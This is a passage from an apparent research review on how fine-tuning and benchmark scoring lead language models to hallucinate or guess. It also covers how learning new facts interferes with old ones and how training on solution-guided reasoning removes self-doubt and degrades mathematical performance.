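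*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar approach on several models and datasets. Changing the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards could reduce wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Supervised training on abstention beforehand, if applied carefully, helped models abstain in more of the cases where they should. The best reward depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal.

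All these methods assume that the model has some internal signal of what it can't answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their datasets contain questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Just before the model wrote its first token, they measured the margin by which its strongest preference for a token that would begin an answer exceeded its strongest preference for one that would begin an abstention. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81 per cent of the time. Yet the models leaned towards answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11 to 41 per cent across models.

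Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small part of each network, typically about 5 per cent of the components they examined. Components in earlier layers build up a preference for answering, and those in later layers counteract it, but often too weakly to make the model abstain. A small classifier that reads these components was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin and reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The models therefore contain information about what they can't answer that their decisions don't fully use, and better training might use it without adding refusals. But no reader with the same prompt could have answered the study's unanswerable questions, so the results may not carry over to facts that a particular model doesn't know. The study also doesn't show what kind of training produced the preference for answering in the earlier layers.

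### Guessing without bad labels

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces a model that guesses, and that popular tests then discourage developers from correcting the guessing. This explanation doesn't depend on fine-tuning data that doesn't match what the model knows. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

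The argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and prove that

$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

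The left side is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, and err_judge is how often the model misjudges the statements in the test. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might plausibly make. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference in how much probability the model and the training text give to the statements that the judge accepts.

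Birthdays show how the bound works. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones and will misjudge many statements about that birthday. The model must then either make many errors when it generates text or be poorly calibrated, and the usual pretraining loss pushes it towards calibration. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would predict the training text poorly.

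Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. They use the number of facts that appear only once to estimate how many others don't appear at all. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes many examples of people admitting that they don't know.

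Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know is closely related to the imitation gap. The author of an obituary in the pretraining data knew the date of birth, but a model that has never seen the date can only imitate the way such authors write. Pretraining therefore has the same mismatch between writer and model as fine-tuning, on a much larger scale. Removing every unknown fact from the fine-tuning data would not produce an honest model, because the pretrained model already guesses when it does not know a fact.

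Later training could correct this, and Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination persists because of the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

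Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, which would count against the remedy on most leaderboards. But when they subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that its wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 per cent of all questions. The other three models also lost accuracy but scored higher under the penalty.

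They also stated the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more often when the stated penalty for an error was higher, but still not often enough. When an error lost as many points as three or nine right answers earned, all four models had negative average scores without the remedy, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Assuming that errors carry no penalty is therefore not the only reason the models guess. They either misjudge how likely they are to be right or answer even when they judge that an error is too likely.

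The evidence that tests cause guessing is partly indirect. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. They affect models through developers, who choose data, rewards and models with the scores in mind. Kang and colleagues tested more directly what such scoring does when it is used as a training reward. Adding 3 to each of their rewards and dividing by 5 doesn't change which policy is best. After this rescaling, the version that penalised abstention gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as most benchmarks do, and training with it produced guessing. The other version gives 0.6 for abstaining instead, and training with it produced abstention.

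Their supervised experiments also show that pretraining and benchmarks do not fully explain why models guess. The TriviaQA models all started from the same pretrained weights, and changing the labels on unfamiliar examples was enough to replace many wrong answers with "I don't know". Pretraining or a benchmark also would not lead a model to split its answers evenly between B and C. Pretraining can explain why a model guesses before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can then strengthen, redirect or suppress the guessing. A developer who relabels the unknown facts can still undo that work by keeping whichever version of the model has the highest benchmark accuracy, because this favours versions that still guess.

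## How learning new facts damages old ones

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the retired engineer's answers until it can repeat that the Millbrook bridge closed in 1974. A user then asks when Tower Bridge opened. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 1894, but now it gives a different year. Schulman's argument concerns questions the model can't answer, so it doesn't obviously cover this error. A second explanation is that learning about Millbrook changed weights the model also uses to recall Tower Bridge, so the new fact interfered with the old one.

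### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To measure this damage, researchers need to know which facts the model had before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed the method that later work builds on in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They prompted Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?", preceding each question with ten different sets of four solved examples in turn. For each set, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, plus 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

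A fact is HighlyKnown if all ten answers generated by picking the most probable token at each step are correct, and MaybeKnown if only some of them are. It is WeaklyKnown if none of those ten is correct but at least one randomly sampled answer is, and Unknown if all 170 answers are wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown facts. The tests were closed-book, so the model had no documents to consult. No subject or answer from the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning couldn't supply the answers. If accuracy fell, the model was making worse use of what it had learned in pretraining.

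The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and when half the dataset was Unknown, its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent. The fall looks small partly because a third of the test questions were about facts the model never knew. When the model was trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6 per cent at the peak to 55.8 per cent. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts stayed at about 98 per cent.

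A simple regression describes most of the variation in accuracy across datasets and training times:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the dataset. Learning every Unknown example in a dataset where half the examples are Unknown therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The formula alone doesn't show that Unknown facts cause the loss, since a model that has learned more of them has also trained for longer. Better evidence is that when the Unknown examples were removed from the data, accuracy barely fell between the peak and 50 passes.

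Gekhman and colleagues suggest two remedies, and both have drawbacks. Early stopping (ending training when accuracy on separate questions peaks) works because the model hasn't yet learned most of the Unknown facts, so it is little use to a developer who wants to teach them. It is also harder when a dataset mixes tasks that peak at different times. Filtering out Unknown facts gave nearly the same peak accuracy and prevented most of the later drop in accuracy, but sorting the whole dataset required more than 15 million model answers.

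Keeping only HighlyKnown facts can filter out too much. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave better overall accuracy (43.6 against 40.5 per cent at the peak), because the model got better at recalling facts it had recalled less reliably.

The model also got worse at kinds of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowing the answer. But they counted it as the same error whether the model had lost a fact or still stored it and failed to produce it, so we can't tell from their accuracy scores which had happened.

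### New people and old memories

Training a model from scratch on invented facts lets researchers know exactly which facts it has seen. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of fictional people, each with a name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They compared its loss with that of an ideal model that has the frequency of each attribute value but no information about any individual. This ideal model resembles the averaged teacher because it assigns each birthplace a probability proportional to its frequency.

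Early in training, the model matched that ideal. Once it began to learn about individuals, its loss on 16,000 people it had never seen rose above the ideal model's. It had become overconfident in the strict sense, giving some wrong birthplaces more probability than their frequency justified, whereas the student in the bridge example was calibrated and sounded confident only because of its wording. The model had not yet been fine-tuned, so learning facts about some people was enough to make it overconfident about others. It was still less confident about people it had not seen than about people in its training data, which might help a developer detect such guesses.

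Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the early collapse. Fine-tuning on people from the original data didn't cause this collapse, even when the model knew them poorly. The model's accuracy on people it had rarely seen rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

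Repetition seems to protect individual facts too. The 2026 paper *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* tracked only 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that a model already knew. The pairs included in fine-tuning were 90 per cent less likely to degrade than the rest.

### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause of the damage. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

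In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 per cent. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. A control model trained only on the known facts finished at 96 per cent, so fine-tuning by itself didn't cause the fall. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern and finished 11 to 12 points below their controls.

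Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes. The model might have learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, it might have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might have disturbed stored facts with similar internal representations. To test these, they taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were alike in both cases, and the model learned all the new facts in both.

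With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. If the model forgot old facts because it lacked capacity, it should have forgotten them in both cases. The researchers also made names that were part realistic and part code. With 10,000 facts each, the drop grew from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became fully realistic. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of these names already ranked in the same order by similarity to those of real cities.

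They explain this with a simplified model of memory in which each name has an internal representation k and each answer has an output direction u. One training step on a new name $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of any answer y for an old name $x_h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(x_h)=\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\big\rangle\,\big\langle k_{x_j},\,k_{x_h}\big\rangle$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two names. The model forgets where Milan is when the score of "Greece" overtakes that of "Italy". Using a random code instead of a name changes the output towards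 "Greece" just as strongly, but it affects Milan less because the code's representation overlaps less with Milan's.

By this account, the model should forget a fact more easily if the right answer initially led by only a small margin. This fits the results, in which accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64 to 43 per cent, a larger drop than for HighlyKnown facts. The derivation makes some unrealistic assumptions, such as that every new fact has a different answer, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

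### Protecting the old facts

The remedy depends on whether the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. If so, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy as the teacher, and continue training on all the facts with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

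The penalty is the forward KL from the saved copy $\theta_1$ to the student, with weight λ = 1. Unlike the teacher in the self-distillation described earlier, this teacher has no privileged context and only preserves how the model behaved before it learned the new facts.

A developer who doesn't want the model to learn the new facts can freeze most of its weights. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. Training only the attention layers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model the question format but almost none of the new facts.

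| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All weights, known and Unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation therefore avoided most of the damage while teaching nearly as many new facts. Penalties on changes to the weights did no better than LoRA. The freezing result is less certain for larger models, because Kaplan and colleagues also report that training the whole attention block wasn't restrictive enough, so they had to train only one part of it.

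The damage was smaller when the training data was more ordinary. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 factual questions. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 82.1 to 86.9 per cent and then lowered it to 79.5. The final score was 7.4 points below the peak, but only 2.6 points, or six questions, below the starting score. Self-distillation finished at 85.2 per cent and attention-only training at 86.0.

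### Two explanations compared

Learned guessing and interference make different predictions, mainly because they concern different questions.

| | Learned guessing | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model could answer before | Little change while the question is still familiar | More errors, especially about names that resemble the new ones |
| Questions it could never answer | More invented answers, fewer admissions of ignorance | Different wrong answers, but no reason to abstain less |
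| Unknown facts relabelled "I don't know" | More abstention on unfamiliar questions | Less damage, because there are no new facts to store |

The experiment with invented places separates the two explanations only for familiar questions. A general habit of guessing should do similar harm whatever the new places are called, but learning facts about places named with codes did almost none. However, the model could already answer every held-out question in that comparison reliably, while Kang and colleagues' default answers apply to unfamiliar questions. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure whether learning facts about the codes made the model more likely to invent answers about places it had never encountered.

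Kang and colleagues' relabelling experiment is still the best evidence on unfamiliar questions, because overwritten facts can't explain why their model abstained on questions whose answers it had never learned.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling, replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know". With the original answers, the model trained on their half-Unknown dataset answered every test question and got 57 per cent wrong, even when they stopped training at the peak. Early stopping had protected its old facts without teaching it to abstain. Relabelling reduced wrong answers to about 22 per cent of all questions. After relabelling, training for 50 passes no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered, which is what interference would predict. However, right answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent of all questions at the peak, so the model was also declining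 questions it could have answered.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught models facts about fictional people and found that learning about new people reduced a model's attention to the name in a question, so it relied more on the surrounding words. This resembles the blind guess described by Kang and colleagues, except that it also happened with people the model had already learned about. The damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by about 17 per cent on tasks that looked similar but meant something different, and by about 7 per cent on tasks that meant the same but looked different.

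Dang and colleagues also undid much of the damage by training a model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up 20 per cent of the data. The model's accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data together worked less well. The model trained on known facts last recovered even on kinds of fact that the final examples didn't cover, so many of the old facts must still have been in the weights, and the model had lost the ability to retrieve them.

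Dang and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, but Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed during fine-tuning and reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention. Kaplan and colleagues' freezing results also show that training only the feed-forward layers is enough to cause the damage. Attention can still shift in that case because its inputs come partly from those layers, so the change Dang and colleagues measured may be a result of the damage as well as a cause.

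Learned guessing and interference can occur in the same model, and the memory formula suggests they may be closely related. Each training example pushes the model's replies to similar questions towards its own answer. The push usually fails if the model has stored a fact with a large margin. For an unfamiliar question, little resists the push, so the reply depends on the answers that similar training examples had in common, whether years, countries or "I don't know". No experiment here tests that link directly.

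A direct test would fine-tune some models on facts about realistic names and others on facts about codes, then test each model on places it could answer questions about before fine-tuning and on places that don't exist. Abstentions would be counted separately from errors. UnknownBench, which *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses to study refusals, has suitable questions. It pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, some of them about invented concepts.

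### What depends on privileged context

Interference doesn't require privileged context. Nobody knew anything about Bergadena, yet learning which country it was in damaged the model's knowledge of real places. Developers can expect the same problem when they update a model with this year's news or train it on falsehoods. The studies by Gekhman, Zucchet, Kaplan, Dang and their colleagues all varied which facts the model had to learn, but none compared a teacher with extra context to one without it.

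Privileged context adds facts to the training data that the student doesn't know. The engineer's memory and the newspaper archive both supply new dates, and learning them may damage the student's knowledge of Tower Bridge. This side effect on other questions is separate from the student's inability to date the Millbrook bridge without the page, and it depends on how thoroughly the student learns the new dates. A student that sees each of 100,000 answers once may store few of them and forget little, yet still learn to answer every such question with a confident date.

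In the closest test of privileged context, Lin and colleagues trained one model on answers that a pretrained model had written unaided, and another on answers from a version that could retrieve documents. The second model was less factual, even though retrieval should have made its training answers better informed. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to new facts in the retrieved text. Those facts could have disrupted the model's existing knowledge, but they could also have taught it to state things it had no basis for.

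## Training on reasoning written with the solution in view

A student that lacks the solution to a mathematics problem may be able to work it out, while it could only guess a missing date. The useful part of the teacher's text is then the working, but having the solution changes how the teacher writes it. In the earlier question about the smaller prime factor of 8,051, someone who doesn't know the answer might divide by 7, 11 and 13, wonder whether there is a quicker way, and eventually notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or 83 × 97. Someone who has the solution can start with the two squares and finish in a line.

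Both arguments are valid, and the second is easier to follow, but it leaves out the failed divisions, the doubt about the method and the decision to change course, which a reader without the solution would have needed. A student trained on many such arguments learns to open with the right idea but gets no practice finding that idea or noticing when it has the wrong one.

### What the solution removes from a trace

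Kim and colleagues measured the change in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that normally reasons at length before it answers. They had it answer 100 mathematics problems, each of which it had solved in one to four of eight attempts, under four conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the problem. In the second, it also contained a full correct solution, including the long reasoning behind it. In the third, it contained the problem and only the short write-up at the end of that solution, about 640 tokens. In the fourth, it contained a response that the model had written earlier with the full solution in view.

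They then counted occurrences of ten uncertainty markers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column is the average count divided by the average length.

| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
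| Earlier guided response | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Responses written with the full solution contained fewer markers of self-doubt than their shorter length would explain. They were a seventh as long as unguided responses. At the unguided rate, 1,873 tokens would contain 26 markers, but these responses contained about 9.

The write-up more than doubled the share of correct answers, but the responses stayed almost as long and expressed almost as much doubt. A model that has the answer can therefore still write as if it were searching for it. The responses became short and confident only when the prompt contained a complete line of reasoning to follow.

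Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how much information each context gives about a correct response. Their argument shows that the full solution gives at least as much as the write-up or the earlier response, since both come from it. It doesn't show which of those two gives more, so that part of the order is based on the results.

Seeing the solution also made the model more certain of its next token in general, and average entropy fell from 0.385 to 0.218. Markers tend to appear where entropy is high (1.34 on average), but they make up only 1.4 per cent of the unguided text. Deleting all of them would lower the average only to about 0.37, so most of the fall occurred at other words.

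### Fine-tuning on correct responses

To see what students learn from such text, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 of its unguided responses and on 800 it had written with the full solution in view. Every response reached the right answer.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
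| Solution-guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on unguided responses changed each score by less than 4 points. Training on solution-guided responses lowered every benchmark score by between 25 and 35 points, which on the two AIME competitions was about two-thirds of the model's accuracy. The guided responses had the larger effect even though they contained roughly a sixth as much text, and training on less text would normally change a model less.

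One of the training problems is to count the ways to place eight rooks on a 9 × 9 board so that all are on squares of the same colour and none attacks another. The unguided response goes through several counting methods that it can't carry out before it gets to the fact that the squares of each colour fall into two separate blocks. The guided response simply states this fact. Both then do the same arithmetic and reach 40,320. A student can copy the arithmetic from either response, but only the unguided one contains an example of abandoning a method that isn't working.

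### When the student writes its own attempts

On-policy self-distillation may not be safer, even though the student never copies the short responses. The informed teacher still scores every word the student generates, and its predictions differ from the student's more than usual at words such as "hmm" and "wait".

Kim and colleagues compared GRPO, which rewards correct answers, with SDPO, a self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues. On the DeepSeek model, GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent on AIME24 and from 89.3 to 91.1 per cent on AMC23. SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the AIME24 score by about 40 per cent and the AMC23 score by about 15 per cent. With only the write-up in the prompt, the student's accuracy fell less but still ended below its starting point.

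Accuracy on AIME24 fell by 46 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and 12 per cent for Qwen3-8B, both with extended reasoning turned on. Qwen3-8B may have expressed more doubt than it needed to, since GRPO also reduced its markers of doubt and left its scores roughly stable. With extended reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B used few of these markers to begin with, and its accuracy fell from 25 to 23 per cent on AIME24 but rose from 67 to 73 per cent on the easier AMC23. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from another model family, also ended with lower accuracy than it started with.

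An AIME24 problem illustrates the kind of error that can result. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The DeepSeek model trained with SDPO worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10, and answered 1,000. It never applied the column condition, which reduces the count to 45. Testing a grid with rows of 000 and 999 would have exposed the mistake, because its columns add up to 27. The model trained with GRPO used both conditions and then checked its result on several grids.

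*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* found a similar pattern by comparing students' answers to the same problems before and after training.

In that 2026 paper, verification words such as "check" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and backtracking and hedging words fell by less. The damage also grew with the amount of privileged context the teacher received.

Kim and colleagues kept the teacher's weights fixed in these runs. When they moved the teacher 5 per cent of the way towards the student after each update, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further. They describe a feedback loop in which the student learns to express less uncertainty, the updated teacher then expresses even less, and the student learns from that teacher. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth only delayed the decline. Zuin, Huet and colleagues found that updating the teacher at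 a moderate rate helped students learn new conventions, so the best rate may depend on whether learning from the teacher helps the student more than it harms it.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains from self-distillation on mathematics, but their teacher had extended reasoning on and their student had it off, so the student could improve by adopting a longer and more careful style. When Kim and colleagues tried this arrangement on Qwen3-1.7B, the student's performance improved at first and then declined. When both teacher and student had extended reasoning on, the student's performance declined throughout.

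### Gains in chemistry, losses in mathematics

In chemistry, SDPO both shortens responses and raises scores. Hübotter and colleagues found the same for other sciences, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, how wide a range of problems the student has to handle.

The chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same set. The programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, although it tested each program more strictly at the end. The mathematics dataset has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems come from elsewhere. Worked solutions for balancing reactions differ but share a method, so a student that has balanced hundreds of reactions can drop the search on the next one without losing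 much.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, shortening responses further began to keep SDPO's training score below GRPO's.

SDPO lowered the student's performance on unseen problems most when it had the fewest training problems, and even training on the full dataset left the student below its starting point. Self-distillation on a narrow set of problems therefore looks effective only when the test is equally narrow. The chemistry results would be more informative if the trained model were also tested on types of chemistry question that were not in its training data.

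### Doubt, length and search

Solution-guided responses are shorter, express less doubt and contain less searching, and any of these could be what harms the student. To isolate doubt, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but changed the credit $A_t$ for every uncertainty marker to

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

Under this penalty, writing "wait" counted against the model even when its answer was right. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, but by less than under SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller because the model could still express doubt in words outside their list. The additional loss of accuracy under SDPO may equally have come from something other than suppressing doubt. The penalty also doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves, because "wait" often introduces an actual check, and a model that stops writing the word may stop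 checking too.

In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed expressions of doubt without showing the model a solution. They told each of five models to reason without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned it on 800 of the correct responses it produced this way. All five got worse. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from solving 15 of the 30 problems on AIME24 to 9, and a 32-billion-parameter version went from 24 to 13.

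This kind of damage can therefore occur without privileged context. But the instruction may also have removed checks and shortened the reasoning. It also affected which problems entered the training set, since the model had to solve them without voicing doubt.

The companion paper also tested the effect of restoring expressions of doubt. The researchers cut off failed attempts by two models that rarely express doubt, inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the models continue. About 15 per cent of these attempts then reached the right answer, more than when the models continued without the inserted sentence.

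When four reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, they had gone wrong only about a quarter of the time, so most of these checks were unnecessary. A teacher with the solution has no reason to make any of them, but a student without it can't tell in advance which ones it needs.

Asking an informed teacher to sound less certain doesn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues told the solution-guided model to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, it wrote about 10 uncertainty markers per 1,000 tokens, nearly three-quarters of the unguided rate. But its responses were still only 3,098 tokens long, and a student trained with this prompt did only slightly better on AIME24 than one trained with the original prompt. The new prompt restored most of the uncertain wording, but probably not much of the search that normally goes with it.

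### A style the student reasons badly in

The style of training data can also lower a model's mathematical ability when the data has nothing to do with mathematics. Researchers fine-tuned models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, and some of the fine-tuned models became much worse at math problems that need long reasoning, while mostly keeping their scores on multiple-choice questions and instruction following. Qwen models lost accuracy even when a stronger model had written the answers, so imitating a weaker teacher can't be the whole explanation.

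Briefly training the student further on chat answers it had written before the fine-tuning usually restored most of its accuracy. The student must therefore have kept much of its ability and been reasoning in a style it used badly. An unusual style isn't always harmful, though, since models trained on their own answers written in a pirate's voice lost little mathematical ability.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on its own responses, so the loss can't be explained by the unfamiliar style of another model. Their unguided set also shows that fine-tuning on 800 of the model's own responses was not harmful in itself. Style could still matter, because a model writes differently when it has a solution to follow. A useful test would be to retrain the damaged model on a few answers it wrote to unrelated questions before the fine-tuning. If it recovered quickly, that would suggest it had lost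 a habit of reasoning but kept the underlying ability.

*Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation. A model that sees a reference answer writes more words to which it would assign low probability without the answer, and performance falls as these words become more common. But they are also more common on harder problems, so the cause is hard to identify. In the experiments with other models' chat answers, how improbable the training text was only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers were harder for the student to predict than chat answers but did much less harm.

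### Stating the answer before deriving it

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled experiment on the effect of seeing the answer, in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, first without the answer and then with the final answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only correct responses and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. In other versions, they changed the length of the responses or the instruction that came with the answer.

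| Responses used for training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95.2% |
| Written without the answer | 95.1% |
| Written without the answer, cut to the length of the guided responses | 95.0% |
| Written to reach a known answer | 78.9% |
| Answer visible, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Answer visible, with two more neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

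Training on responses written towards a known answer lowered the student's scores by 16 points on MATH-500 and 27 points on the harder AIME problems. It made no difference on the easiest MATH-500 problems or on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. In programming, the student still lost 9 to 10 points, even though every training response passed its tests.

The third row of the table shows that shorter training text doesn't explain the loss. Accuracy can also fall whether the students' own responses grow or shrink. Lee and colleagues found that training on guided responses made the student write more at test time, about 17,900 characters on average compared with 13,900, and run out of space more often before answering. The students trained with SDPO wrote less.

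Lee and colleagues traced much of the damage to where the answer first appears. They divided the guided responses into those that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning and those that stated it later or not at all. Training on the first group gave 64.2 per cent, and training on the second gave 86.2 per cent. Training on unguided responses to the same two groups of problems gave 94.0 and 94.8 per cent, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

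They then deleted the line that first stated the answer from each response in the early group. This removed about 1.4 per cent of a typical response and raised the student's accuracy from 64.2 to 88.8 per cent. The deletion added no search or doubt to the reasoning, so a lack of either can explain only a smaller part of the loss. A student that copies the habit of stating the answer early has to guess it, and may then treat the guess as evidence, as a latching student does, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

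The instruction had a larger effect than seeing the answer. This fits the earlier finding that a short write-up left the DeepSeek model's reasoning almost unchanged, and it suggests that a full solution does more harm than an answer alone. Both studies tested the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On 500-problem mathematics tests, the model scored 7 points lower after guided training than after unguided training when the guidance was the final answer, and 25 points lower when it was a full solution. The studies also used different prompts, training problems and test procedures, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

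Hiding the answer from the text doesn't reliably remove its influence. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a visible answer c reduces the model's uncertainty at each token of a reasoning trace y:

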